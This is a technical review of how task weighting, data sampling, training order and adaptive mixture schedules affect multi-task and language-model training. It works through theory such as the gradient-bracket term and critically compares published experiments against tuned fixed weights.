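The squared terms favour flat regions, where gradients are small. The last term, which Dherin calls the conflict term, is lowest where the two gradients point in opposite directions. Joint training is therefore slightly biased towards models on which the tasks conflict.

For a step on task 1 followed by a step on task 2, the flow is

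$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla\!\left(L_1 + L_2 + \frac{h}{4}\|g_1\|^2 + \frac{h}{4}\|g_2\|^2\right) + \frac{h}{2}\,(H_2 g_1 - H_1 g_2)$$

Here the bracket replaces the conflict term. Swapping the tasks reverses the bracket's sign, so the bracket averages to zero if the order is random each time. Alternating single-task batches in random order therefore avoids the bias towards opposed gradients that comes from putting both tasks in every batch, even though the two schedules give each task the same exposure.

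The bracket is generally not the gradient of any function, although Dherin's abstract describes both results as modified losses. With two quadratic losses, the bracket fails the symmetry test from the previous section whenever $H_1H_2$ and $H_2H_1$ differ. In that case, a run that always takes its steps in the same order can lack a potential function.

### When later training erases the order

In the quadratic example, a final phase of equal weights almost removes the effect of order. After five units of time in this phase, the results that started at −0.40 and +0.40 are both within 0.003 of zero.

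The same happens whenever the final phase uses constant weights and their weighted sum F is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is at least some m > 0 in every direction. If two models θ and θ′ both train on F, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|\theta-\theta'\|^2 = -2(\theta-\theta')\cdot\big(\nabla F(\theta)-\nabla F(\theta')\big) \le -2m\,\|\theta-\theta'\|^2$$

so the distance between them shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-mt}$. A long enough final phase erases whatever came before it, including any adaptive schedule, and the final weights alone determine the model. In Rukhovich and colleagues' quadratic runs, models with different starting points but the same constant weights all reached the same pair of losses.

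However, "long enough" can be very long. The curvatures in those runs fall off so steeply that the average loss has curvature below $10^{-7}$ in some direction. A difference between two models in that direction would take more than ten million units of time to shrink by a factor of $e$, although it would barely affect either loss.

Without convexity, an early phase can permanently determine the result. In the two-dip example, the model starts at x = 0 and again trains on each task for one unit of time. Training on task 1 first moves the model to 0.75, and training on task 2 then moves it back only to 0.53. Training with equal weights from there leads to 0.96, in task 1's dip, and the model stays there however long the final phase lasts. Training on the tasks in the opposite order leads to −0.96.

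The earlier task now has the advantage, because task 2's loss is nearly flat at 0.75 and its gradient is too weak to undo the effect of training on task 1. The bracket at x = 0 is $8/e^2$, or about 1.08, with the opposite sign to the quadratic case. So later training does not always count for more. A new phase of unequal weights could still move the model to the other side. From 0.96, returning to the middle would take about 3.9 units of training on task 2 alone. Large or noisy steps might also carry the model across.

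Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, measured how fast the effect of training order fades in a language model with four billion parameters. Each run trained two models on the same data in opposite orders, then gave both the same 16 further updates on a third kind of text. Sweeney tracked how much of the difference between the two models still pointed along the original bracket. In 18 of the 20 runs, the difference pointed that way to begin with. Among those runs, the median share left was 27% after four updates, 14% after eight and 7% after sixteen. This measure covers only one direction, so the models could still differ in others, as the two-dip models do when they settle on opposite sides.

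### Predicting forgetting

Dherin conjectured that a nonzero bracket between tasks may be linked to catastrophic forgetting. In November 2026, Kwapong tested this by training small networks with plain SGD, first to tell two classes of image apart (the old task) and then to tell two other classes apart (the new task). Kwapong measured forgetting as the rise in test loss on the old task.

Forgetting was almost the same as the gap in the old task's loss between the two training orders, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 1.00, where 1 means that the runs rank the same on both measures. Kwapong notes that the two measures agree almost by construction, because a network that learns the old task last ends near that task's optimum.

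The harder test was to predict forgetting from the first 20 steps on the new task, about 5% of the total, without the old task's data. Kwapong estimated the length of the bracket vector from the old task's stored gradient and the 20 leading directions of its Hessian. Kwapong compared this estimate with the penalty from elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a standard method. The penalty measures how far the weights have moved, counting those that matter most to the old task more heavily. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with forgetting.

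| | Digits | Clothing | Photos, pretrained features | Photos, small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a task after learning it | 99% | 99% | 97% | 78% |
| Slow forgetting: bracket | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.76 | −0.12 |
| Slow forgetting: EWC | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Fast forgetting: bracket | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Fast forgetting: EWC | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.47 |

Forgetting was slow when each task had its own outputs, and accuracy on the three well-learned datasets fell by only about 1% on average. When the tasks shared outputs, forgetting was fast and accuracy fell by between 19% and 35%. Part of the bracket's weakness in the fast case comes from the stored summary, which describes the old task at weights the network soon moves away from. With the old data available, the bracket's correlations were 0.69, 0.67 and 0.81 on the same three datasets.

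The failure in the last column has a different cause. The small network had only half learned the old task, so the old task's gradient was still 94% as long as the new task's in the slow case, compared with 4% to 7% on the other datasets. A step on the new task then has a first-order effect on the old task's loss, changing it by about $-\eta\, g_{old}\cdot g_{new}$. The bracket omits this effect because first-order effects are the same in both orders. The same photographs gave a correlation of 0.76 when the network used pretrained features and learned the old task well. This supports the explanation, although the model changed too.

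It is less clear that the bracket measures an effect of order here. The single term $H_{old}\,g_{new}$ did about as well as the full bracket on the three well-learned datasets. This term measures how strongly the old task's loss curves in the direction of the new task's gradient, so it would predict damage without any comparison to the reverse order. In longer, five-task sequences with slow forgetting, estimating the rise in the old loss directly from the same stored summary worked better than the bracket on digits and clothing.

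### Ranking the order of training data

*The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, from June 2026, uses the bracket to choose a training order. Sweeney takes two source datasets and a target dataset, computes P with the target's loss as L, and trains on source 1 first if P is negative. This predicts which order to use without a trial run of either.

In 1,020 trials on a language model with about one billion parameters, the bracket correctly predicted the better order 93% of the time with one SGD step per source. The same initial prediction was correct 82% of the time with 20 steps per source and 65% with 50. In a smaller one-step test, the bracket scored 93.6%, while the simpler rule of ending on the source whose gradient is closer in direction to the target's scored 77.5%. These trials updated only two weight matrices in the model's last layer, and the order made little difference to the target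 loss, 0.0003 on average at a learning rate of 0.001.

For more than two sources, Sweeney adds up each source's pairwise scores and sorts by the total. With three sources, this method found the best of the six orders in 79% of cases, while scoring all six orders in full found it in 87.5%. With 85 programming languages and Python as the target, the sorted order did better than about 99% of 500 random orders after one step per language.

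Under AdamW, which most developers use to train language models, the method did little better than tossing a coin. Its accuracy was 48% after five steps per source, 57% after 20 and 47% after 50. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, offers an explanation. Because AdamW uses a running average of gradients, each gradient takes effect gradually. If the average keeps a fraction β of its old value at each step, the gradient from step r of K has had only

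$$1-\beta^{\,K-r+1}$$

of its full effect by the end. With β = 0.9 and 16 steps, that is 0.81 for the first gradient and 0.10 for the last. Swapping two tasks therefore changes the result in proportion to η instead of η², and for small steps this outweighs the bracket. In Sweeney's replays, the variance between orders grew as η⁴ under SGD and as η² with a running average.

For a simple running average, the effect still to come at the end of a run is about nine steps' worth of gradient, regardless of the run's length. The bracket's contribution grows with the product of the two phases' lengths, so it may still matter more than this remaining effect when the phases are long.

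In short runs, shuffling the data can change the loss more than changing the weights does. Sweeney fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on mathematics and code in two mixtures, 50/50 and 70/30, with 25 random orders of each. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the average difference in loss between the mixtures was 0.0008, and the standard deviation between orders was 0.0017. A developer who compared one run of each mixture would have ranked them wrongly about a third of the time.

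## Experiments comparing sampling with loss weighting

Sampling and loss weighting can have the same average gradient and still give different results because of gradient noise, the optimiser's response to that noise, or repeated data. Researchers have compared the two methods in translation, image and language models, but few of the experiments isolate one of these causes.

### Translation with matched weights

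In *Upsample or Upweight?*, Li and colleagues paired English-to-Romanian translation (about 600,000 sentence pairs) with one of three larger tasks, English to French (40 million), Czech (56 million) or Chinese (55 million). They sampled the data at temperatures of 2, 3 and 5, and compared each run with one that kept the natural proportions and used the matching loss weights. For Czech and Romanian at temperature 5, Romanian supplies 29% of the examples in the temperature-sampled run and 1% in the weighted run, where each Romanian pair has a loss weight of 27.

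For Czech and Romanian, the variance of the batch gradient's length was 2.25 under weighting and 0.62 under sampling. Sampling lowered the validation loss faster at every temperature, and the gap grew with the temperature. The noise calculation predicts this widening gap, because higher temperatures require larger loss weights on Romanian.

Sampling was also more prone to overfitting. With French as the large task, the model overfitted Romanian at temperatures 3 and 5 before it had finished learning French, so no stopping point suited both languages. Li and colleagues still report that sampling and weighting reach the same validation loss with enough training. For the runs that overfitted, they presumably mean the lowest validation loss rather than the final one.

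These results refute the claim that the two methods give equally good models after any given amount of training. They don't contradict the proof, which covers only average gradients at the same parameters. They also don't show how much of the speed difference comes from noise alone, because every run used Adam with a peak learning rate of 0.0005 and weighting may need a lower rate. Rukhovich and colleagues treat the two methods as equivalent in theory but use sampling because it performs better in practice.

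### Sampling heavily at first

Li and colleagues used these findings to design Cooldown, a pre-set schedule that samples at temperature 5 for the first half of training and in natural proportions for the second. The aim is to learn the small tasks quickly and then stop repeating their data before the model overfits.

They tested Cooldown on a model that translates English into several other languages, using BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human translations. Compared with sampling in natural proportions throughout, Cooldown lost 0.2 points on the languages with the most data. It gained on the languages with the least data, but the size of the gain is unclear. It is 3.1 points in the paper's text, 2.0 based on the averages in its table, and about 2.9 based on the table's scores for the four individual languages. Those four gains range from 0.2 points for Uyghur to 5.5 for Hausa.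 Compared with a constant temperature of 5, Cooldown did about equally well on the languages with little data and gained 1.5 points on those with the most.

Cooldown did better still in language modelling, where the data ranged from 2,733 billion tokens of English to 1 billion of Swahili. On all four languages, its validation loss was lower than with a constant temperature of 5 or 100. Natural proportions (a temperature of 1) did slightly better on English but far worse on Chinese and Swahili. But both experiments tried only three constant temperatures, 1, 5 and 100. A temperature of 2 or 3 might have come closer to Cooldown, so the results don't show that Cooldown beats the best fixed weights.

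In a smaller test on Chinese and Romanian that held exposure constant, Li and colleagues compared 15,000 steps at temperature 5 followed by 15,000 at temperature 1 with the reverse order. Starting at 5 led to faster learning and a better result on Romanian, and Chinese was little worse. In the earlier quadratic example, by contrast, the task with more training at the end had the advantage. Overfitting may explain the difference. The quadratic example has none, whereas ending at temperature 5 repeats the Romanian data most heavily just before training stops.

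### Isolating noise and repetition

*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that a language model trained for 100 passes on one small dataset, with no second task, reached its lowest validation loss on pass 16. The loss rose for the rest of the run. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) reports the same pattern of early benefit and later overfitting for high-quality text. It also describes a schedule that monitors memorisation and can safely repeat such text beyond the usual four passes. Repetition alone could therefore explain the overfitting on Romanian, but not why learning was faster with sampling.

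Diffusion models allow a comparison in which no task has a small dataset. These image generators learn to remove random noise from pictures, and each noise level is effectively a separate task. The program can add any level of noise to any picture, so training more often on one level doesn't exhaust its data. *Improved Noise Schedule for Diffusion Training* (2024) compared two ways of emphasising the middle levels, sampling them more often and giving them larger loss weights. On a measure of image quality where lower is better, the baseline scored 10.85, weighting 8.88 and sampling 7.98, so weighting achieved about two thirds of the improvement from sampling. The remaining gap probably comes from gradient noise or the optimiser's response to it, but the comparison has only one score per method and no estimate of how much scores vary between runs.

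Salmani and colleagues tested noise more directly. They randomly split images of handwritten digits into two groups and gave wrong labels to about a fifth of one group. They then trained a small network for 500 steps, with at most one pass through each group. Their variance-aware sampler changed how many examples came from each group but corrected for this in the loss, so the objective stayed the same. The sampler made no useful difference, which they attribute to the images being so similar that both groups had similar gradient noise. Changing the loss weights improved accuracy, but it also changed the objective.

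In one of Salmani and colleagues' regression experiments, the loss weights that are optimal for a fully trained linear model performed poorly. They suggest that training was still far from convergence. Weights that are optimal at convergence can therefore be a poor choice for a run that stops early.

In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained models on datasets with classes of unequal size, using AdamW and three random seeds. They either sampled the classes equally or gave the smaller classes larger loss weights. They measured accuracy on the group that the model handled worst, such as blond men in a set of celebrity photographs. Over long runs, this accuracy followed a similar course under both methods, and on the two most imbalanced datasets it collapsed as training continued. They attribute the collapse to overfitting on a rare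 group.

Two features of these runs could explain the agreement. The class ratios were at most 7.9 to 1, so no loss weight exceeded 8. At that ratio, if all gradients are the same length, the earlier formula gives a mean squared gradient about 2.5 times as large with weighting as with sampling, compared with 8.3 times for Czech and Romanian at temperature 5. The runs also continued until the models almost fitted their training data, by which point the models had trained on the rare examples many times under both methods.

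### Changing the weight while the data stay fixed

*Beyond Data Schedule*, from October 2026, keeps the data fixed and changes only the loss weights. Li and colleagues trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens. In the main comparison, 26.25 billion of these were general web text and 3.75 billion were mathematics problems with solutions, a ratio of 7:1. Every run at this ratio used the same tokens in the same order. After 20,000 of the 57,220 steps, they began multiplying the mathematics loss by a constant from 1 to 7. They repeated this at 3:1 and also trained an unweighted model at 1:1.

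The scores are percentages of correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The third column gives mathematics' share of the total weight after step 20,000, calculated from the tokens that enter the loss.

| Text to mathematics | Loss weight on mathematics | Share of weight | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
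| 7:1 | 1 | 10% | 31.4 | 27.7 |
| 7:1 | 2 | 18% | 32.3 | 38.6 |
| 7:1 | 3 | 25% | 32.1 | 42.5 |
| 7:1 | 7 | 44% | 31.2 | 49.0 |
| 3:1 | 1 | 20% | 32.2 | 43.7 |
| 3:1 | 2 | 34% | 32.2 | 51.4 |
| 3:1 | 3 | 44% | 31.8 | 56.7 |
| 3:1 | 7 | 64% | 30.9 | 58.2 |
| 1:1 | 1 | 44% | 31.7 | 59.9 |

At 7:1, doubling the weight on mathematics improved both the MMLU and GSM8K scores. These runs used Muon, an optimiser designed for weight matrices, with AdamW for the remaining parameters. The same change raised both scores under AdamW alone and under ActGD, which the paper introduces. The gains were 0.7 to 0.9 points on MMLU and 5.6 to 10.9 on GSM8K. Since the data were identical, how much a model sees of a task doesn't determine how well it learns that task. Each run still used a fixed weighted sum after step 20,000, so the result doesn't show that such sums are inadequate.

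Three rows of the table have the same nominal weights, with 44% on mathematics. Their GSM8K scores rise from 49.0 to 56.7 to 59.9 as the amount of mathematics the model was trained on increases. The 1:1 mixture also beat the 7:1 mixture with a weight of 7, by 13.3 points under AdamW and 7.6 points under ActGD.

The weights took effect only after about a third of the steps, so the weighted runs put less total weight on mathematics than the 1:1 run. This cannot explain the whole gap, because the 3:1 run with a weight of 7 put about 49% of its weight on mathematics, averaged over all steps, and still scored below the 1:1 run on both tests. Repetition is an unlikely explanation, because the paper's mathematics collection has 17.2 billion tokens and the 1:1 run used 15 billion. The 1:1 run had more varied problems and less noisy mathematics gradients, and the design cannot separate their effects.

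### Does weighting beat a better mixture?

Li and colleagues conclude that changing the loss weights reaches better trade-offs than changing the mixture. Much of the apparent gain from weighting at 7:1 comes from a weak baseline, since the unweighted 3:1 mixture beats the unweighted 7:1 mixture on both GSM8K and MMLU. The best evidence for weighting is that the 3:1 mixture with a weight of 2 scored 7.7 points higher on GSM8K than the unweighted 3:1 mixture and about the same on MMLU.

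However, they tested no unweighted mixture between 3:1 and 1:1, and a 2:1 mixture might have done as well as the weighted run. On a plot of the two scores, a straight line between the 3:1 and 1:1 results passes only 0.27 points of MMLU below the weighted result. That gap is smaller than the standard error of an MMLU score, which is roughly 0.4 points with about 14,000 questions, and each result comes from a single training run.

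The benchmarks also differ from the task losses that a weighted sum combines. In three smaller models, an adaptive version of the method lowered the validation loss on mathematics by about 6 to 7% and raised the loss on general text by 0.3 to 0.5%. This is an ordinary trade-off, even though the largest of the three models improved on both benchmarks. MMLU includes mathematics questions, so extra emphasis on mathematics might raise its score directly.

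Li and colleagues explain their results by noting that the sampling share that gives a domain the best exposure may not give it the best influence on the parameters. Their regression analysis, described earlier, supports this for plain SGD, but none of these runs used plain SGD.

The adaptive version, called LARE, chooses the weights during training. Its weighting rule comes from a classification problem with a small fraction of wrong labels. Near the best solution to that problem, the typical length of a single example's gradient is proportional to the square root of the loss, so dividing each domain's loss by that square root makes the gradient noise comparable across domains. LARE computes the weights from running averages of the current losses, then rescales them so that their average over the tokens in the loss is 1.

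The test for a potential function shows what this rule optimises. If $\pi_i$ is domain i's share of the tokens in the loss, the weighted gradient is proportional to the gradient of

$$\sum_i \pi_i \sqrt{L_i}$$

The rescaling changes only the speed of training. With small gradient steps and no delay in the averages, LARE would therefore follow the same path as gradient descent on this single objective, even though LARE's loss weights change throughout training.

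At 7:1, LARE ended up weighting mathematics about 2.3 times as heavily as general text. It scored 32.2 on MMLU and 39.8 on GSM8K, close to the scores from the run with a fixed weight of 2. In a run on 240 billion tokens that also included code, it raised GSM8K from 29.7 to 46.8 and MMLU from 34.1 to 35.0 compared with unweighted training. It was less useful when mathematics already had plenty of data. At 1:1, GSM8K rose by 5 to 6 points under all three optimisers, but MMLU fell by 0.5 to 0.9 points.

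The smallest model, with 124 million parameters and 2.5 billion training tokens, scored 2.7% on GSM8K without LARE and 1.7% with it, even though LARE lowered its mathematics loss by 5.7%. LARE raised the score of a model with 774 million parameters and 15.7 billion training tokens from 11.4% to 18.7%. When a model can solve almost none of the problems, an improvement in its loss may not show up in its score.

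## Experiments comparing adaptive schedules with tuned fixed weights

LARE's advantage over a well-chosen fixed loss weight was that it required no search for the weight. An adaptive schedule has to beat the best fixed weights that a careful search can find to show that reacting to the model improves on a fixed weighted sum. Papers that introduce adaptive methods have typically compared them with equal weights, which are easier to beat.

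### The dispute of 2018 to 2022

Researchers first debated how adaptive schedules compare with tuned fixed weights in work on image and translation models, mostly between 2018 and 2022. GradNorm, MGDA and PCGrad were three of the best-known adaptive methods.

GradNorm adjusts the loss weights during training to keep the tasks' weighted gradients at similar lengths. A task that has improved less than the others gets a longer target length, and a setting called α controls how much longer.

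MGDA, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm described earlier, chooses the task weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible. A small step against this gradient lowers every task's loss, if any step can. For two perpendicular gradients of lengths 1 and 10, it assigns weights of 0.99 and 0.01, so the task with the short gradient dominates unless the program rescales the gradients first.

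When two gradients point more than 90 degrees apart, PCGrad removes from each the part that opposes the other, then adds the results. For example, gradients of (1, 0) and (−1, 1) become (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). Their sum equals 2 times the first original gradient plus 1.5 times the second, so here PCGrad acts as another rule for setting loss weights.

Xin and colleagues compared these three and two other methods with a full sweep of fixed weights. For translation from English to French and Chinese, they trained models with French sampling rates from 10% to 90% and plotted the resulting front. They used the same batch size and number of steps for all models and tuned the learning rate for every method. The adaptive methods all fell on the fixed-weight front, as they also did with French and German. In most of the runs whose weights they plotted, the adaptive weights hardly changed during training.

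With French and Romanian, the training losses again formed a trade-off front, and the adaptive methods lay on it. On test sentences, however, a fixed mixture of about 30% Romanian and 70% French was best for both languages. The adaptive methods ended up near equal weights and did much worse. With equal weights, training repeats the small Romanian dataset more often, and a rule that uses only training losses or gradients cannot detect the resulting overfitting.

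Comparing the methods at an equal number of steps favoured the adaptive ones, because most of them compute a separate gradient for each task, which makes each step slower. MGDA ran at 4.8 steps per second and fixed weights at 11.5. In the time MGDA took, a developer could train a fixed-weight model with four times as many layers. On French and Chinese, the larger model's front was better than the smaller model's at every point.

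Xin and colleagues also measured how easily tuning can produce an apparent gain by simulating developers who try three widely spaced learning rates and keep the best. The standard deviation of the results across different choices of the three rates was six to seven times that across random seeds at a single setting. A researcher who tunes this coarsely can therefore mistake a lucky learning rate for a better method, even after repeating the final run several times.

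### Equal weights and random weights

In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) gave every task a weight of one instead of tuning the weights. They added standard protections against overfitting, such as early stopping and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. No specialised method consistently beat this baseline on their image and reinforcement-learning benchmarks. On pictures of two overlapping digits, ten runs of each method gave overlapping confidence intervals, and training with equal weights was among the fastest. They suggest that specialised methods work partly by limiting overfitting.

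The digit test could show almost nothing about trade-offs, because most methods drove both training losses almost to zero. Xin and colleagues also disagree with part of the explanation, because the adaptive methods in their experiments usually reached different points on the Pareto front from equal weights. Better regularisation alone would therefore not make equal weights equivalent to the adaptive methods.

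Lin, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed random weighting, which draws new loss weights at every step without using any measurements of the model. If the weights have equal averages, the expected gradient is the same as under equal weights, and the method adds only noise. They argued that this noise helps training escape poor local minima. Random weighting did no better than equal weights in Kurin and colleagues' digit test. It is still a useful control, because a tie with it gives no evidence that an adaptive method's measurements of the model help.

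Equal fixed weights are often a weak choice. Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, varied the weights for many pairs of image tasks and image domains. The best weights were rarely 50/50, even when the developer's goal was the plain average of the two losses. The ranking of weights was often similar in small and large models, so a developer can search with a small one. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of tasks. With eleven tasks, fixing one task's weight and trying three values for each of the others would take 3¹⁰ = 59,049 runs.

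### Harder combinations of tasks

Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, judged the specialised methods more favourably. They argue that the earlier tests used tasks that were too similar or interfered too little. When a network classified two overlapping digits, or redrew them, most adaptive methods chose weights near 50/50, and equal weights did about as well.

They then made the problems harder. One network classified one of two digits and reconstructed the other. Another handled three street-scene tasks, with 19 object classes instead of the usual 7, and a third predicted eleven properties of molecules. They tuned each method's settings by grid search, then trained with the best settings ten times on the digits and at least three times on the other problems.

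For each problem, they also took the loss weights from an adaptive run, smoothed them over time and trained a new model with the final values as fixed weights. The table gives the average percentage change in performance compared with a separate model for each task, so higher is better.

| | Equal weights | Fixed weights from an adaptive run | Best adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 tasks | −9.0 | −3.3 | −2.1 |
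| Street scenes, 3 tasks | −5.3 | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| Molecules, 11 tasks | −135.7 | −53.7 | −53.6 |

The fixed weights achieved 84%, 93% and almost 100% of the adaptive methods' improvement over equal weights. Unlike the replay described earlier, these runs kept each task's weight constant throughout training. This worked because the adaptive weights settled later in training. Nobody searched for better fixed weights around these values, so the small remaining gaps are weak evidence that adapting helps. The last column also shows the best of several adaptive methods on each problem, and selecting the best method is a form of tuning.

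Fixed weights had one clear disadvantage, which was that their results could vary widely between runs. On the molecules, repeated runs with the weights taken from the best adaptive setting gave results from about −50% to −95%. The figure in the table comes from a different set, extracted at a lower learning rate. Some adaptive methods were unreliable too. One crashed in most runs on the molecules, another failed to converge, and a third scored −186.9, well below equal weights.

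On the digits, the average does not show the trade-off between classification and redrawing. With equal weights, classification was 1.0% worse than with a single-task model and redrawing was 16.9% worse. With CAGrad, the best adaptive method there, they were 1.7% and 2.6% worse. Compared with equal weights, CAGrad made classification slightly worse and redrawing much better, a trade-off that changing the fixed weights can also produce. Two versions of random weighting averaged −9.8 and −10.3, slightly worse than equal weights.

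Many of the specialised methods compute a separate gradient for each task, so methods trained for the same length again used different amounts of compute. FAMO, which uses only the losses and takes about as long to train as equal weights, scored −56.9 on the molecules, close to the best result.

### DoReMi

Sweeping the mixture for a large language model would require a full pretraining run for every point on the front. DoReMi, which Xie, Pham and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead uses small models to search for a mixture in three steps.

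1. Train a small reference model on a default mixture and record its loss on each domain, such as web pages or code.
2. Train a second small model while a reweighting rule gives more weight to the domains where this model is furthest behind the reference.
3. Average the weights over the second run and train the large model on that fixed mixture.

If $d_i$ is the second model's loss on domain i minus the reference model's loss, the rule in step 2 is

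$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\, e^{\eta d_i}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{\eta d_j}}$$

where η is now the step size for the weights. For two domains with weights of 0.5, gaps of 1 and 0, and η = 0.1, the new weights are 0.525 and 0.475. The program then mixes in a small equal share for every domain so that no weight reaches zero. It uses the gap instead of the loss itself because some text is hard for any model to predict, and training more on it would achieve little.

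Step 2 is a game between the model, which is trained to lower the weighted gap, and the reweighting rule, which is designed to raise it. In such games with convex losses, the players' average choices approach a solution, which is a reason to average the task weights. That guarantee does not extend to neural networks, and average weights already failed in the two-dip example.

DoReMi trains the large model on a fixed mixture, so if it beats a default mixture, that is evidence that its fixed weights are better. The comparison doesn't test whether the weights should change while the large model trains.

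### Language-model mixtures that change

Three recent studies favour mixtures that respond to the state of training. *DataFlex* tests DoReMi alongside online data mixing (ODM), which changes the large model's mixture using the recent loss on each domain. Zhao and colleagues test RegMix-D, the extension of RegMix described earlier, changing the mixture five times. In *TiKMiX*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use gradients to estimate how much extra weight on each domain would help on a set of validation tasks, then choose the mixture for the next stage.

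The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For RegMix-D and TiKMiX, the fixed mixture is RegMix's.

| | Model size | Training tokens | Fixed mixture | Changing mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DataFlex*, MMLU | 1.5 billion | 30 billion | 25.5 (natural), 26.0 (DoReMi) | 25.6 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 13 tests | 1 billion | 25 billion | 47.4 | 47.9 to 48.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, 9 tests | 1 billion | 1,000 billion | 43.9 | 45.5 and 45.9 |
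| Wang and colleagues, larger model | 7 billion | 700 billion | 55.3 | 56.0 |

The MMLU scores in the first row are uninformative. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%, and the standard error is about 0.4 points. ODM's loss is better evidence. Its overall log perplexity (the average loss per token) was 3.43 after 30 billion tokens, compared with 3.58 for natural proportions. In a separate pair of runs, ODM was slightly worse after 6 billion tokens, at 4.24 against 4.22.

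But nobody had tuned the natural proportions, and each result comes from a single run. The learning rates in the 30-billion-token runs also differed, at 0.00015 for ODM and 0.00025 for natural proportions. Something besides the mixture seems to have affected the baseline. Its loss on scientific papers was 3.51 in the 6-billion-token run and 4.54 in the 30-billion-token run, although the proportions were the same and the second run had five times as much data. ODM used only 2% more computing time than the baseline, whereas DoReMi used 79% more, including its two small models.

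Zhao and colleagues compared RegMix-D with a stronger baseline, the fixed mixture tuned with small models in the RegMix paper. They trained the large model with the same settings for both methods. Training took 21.8 hours with RegMix and 21.9 with the online version of RegMix-D, so compute was nearly equal. A version of RegMix-D that used only 128 small models in its search, compared with RegMix's 512, still scored higher than RegMix.

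It is less clear that the gain exceeds chance, because each large-model score comes from one seed. All 26 configurations of RegMix-D that Zhao and colleagues tried beat RegMix, but they were all compared with the same RegMix run, so an unlucky run would make every configuration look better. With 3, 5, 7 and 9 switches, the online version scored 48.0, 48.4, 48.0 and 48.4. If this up-and-down pattern is mostly chance, a typical chance difference is around 0.4 points, and the main gains of 0.5 to 1.0 are only somewhat larger. The validation loss on web text supports a real improvement, since it was lower in all four main RegMix-D runs.

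TiKMiX has the largest gain but a weaker baseline. Wang and colleagues reused mixtures from earlier papers and rescaled them to fit the 26 domains in their own web data, so RegMix's proportions were tuned for a different collection of text. They chose TiKMiX's proportions for the new collection, using estimated effects on validation tasks that included four of the benchmarks in the final comparison. TiKMiX also improved scores on most of the other benchmarks.

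Compute was nearly equal because the search took less than 0.1% of the operations needed to train the model. Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs, so it is unknown how the gains of 2.0 and 0.7 points compare with random variation. When they chose mixtures by loss instead of estimated influence, the smaller model scored 44.1 to 44.3, slightly above RegMix's 43.9. TiKMiX's advantage may therefore come more from how it chooses a mixture than from changing the mixture during training.

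### Re-optimising halfway through

In *MergeMix*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) directly compared one well-chosen mixture with one they re-optimised during the run. They worked on mid-training, a late phase of language-model pretraining that uses smaller, selected datasets. Their model had 8 billion parameters and used 1.4 billion of them for each token. It had already trained on 2 trillion tokens, and mid-training added 200 billion.

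To find a mixture, they trained a separate copy of the model on each of four kinds of data: mathematics, code, question-and-answer examples, and general text. They averaged the copies' parameters in different proportions, tested the averaged models on benchmarks, and used the best-scoring proportions as the data mixture. For short training runs, this is a reasonable substitute for training a model on each mixture. To first order, averaging the copies adds up the same gradients in the same proportions as training on the mixed data, and the results differ only in terms that involve the Hessians.

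The resulting fixed mixture averaged 58.4 on the benchmarks, compared with 57.9 for a mixture tuned by hand by the company's data team and 54.2 for natural proportions. Wang and colleagues then repeated the search halfway through mid-training and used the new mixture for the second half. The new mixture was very similar to the first, and switching to it made a negligible difference to performance. Apart from the second search, the two schedules had the same training budget.

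They conclude that the best mixture is a stable property of the mid-training task. One re-optimisation in one phase is weak evidence for such a general claim. Because the two mixtures were so similar, the experiment also couldn't show what a large change would have done. Each search looked for one good set of proportions to use from the current model onwards, so it would not have found a schedule that puts most of the mathematics first and most of the code later.

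### Choosing weights one step ahead

An adaptive rule can also move away from the right mixture. Das, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More*, study methods that update the mixture to lower a validation loss. Many of these methods are greedy, meaning that they consider only the effect of the next training step. Das and colleagues give an example with one parameter θ and two training domains:

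$$L_{\text{train}} = w\,\frac{\theta^2}{2} + (1-w)\,\frac{(\theta-1)^2}{2}, \qquad L_{\text{val}} = \frac{\theta^2}{2}$$

The validation loss is the same as the first domain's loss, so the best fixed weight on that domain is w = 1. Training starts at a large negative θ with w = 0.5. Gradient steps on either domain's loss increase θ, but steps on the second are larger because its minimum is further away. A greedy rule therefore shifts weight to the second domain, which lowers the validation loss faster at first but has its minimum at a different θ.

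For example, if training starts at θ = −10 with a learning rate of 0.1, and the weights follow an exponential update like DoReMi's with a step size of 1, the first domain's weight falls from 50% to about 0.1% in about 22 steps. The weight starts to recover once θ becomes positive, but it doesn't return to 50% until roughly step 100. Das and colleagues prove that if training starts far enough away, the greedy rule finishes with almost no weight on the right domain. Looking more steps ahead solves the problem, and the number of steps needed grows only with the logarithm of the starting distance.

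With a limited number of training steps, N, looking further ahead means updating the weights less often. For strongly convex losses, they show that the best interval between updates grows like $\log N$ with exact gradients. With noisy gradients, their error bound is lowest at an interval that grows like $\sqrt{N\log N}$. For 5,000 steps, these expressions are about 9 and 200, though the theory does not specify the constant factors.

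The experiment used digit images in three training domains: ordinary, rotated, and with some wrong labels. The validation images were rotated. The experiment compared different update intervals over the same total number of training steps. Intermediate intervals gave the lowest validation loss and the most weight on the rotated domain. The experiment did not include a tuned fixed mixture, so it cannot show that the best adaptive rule beats fixed weights.

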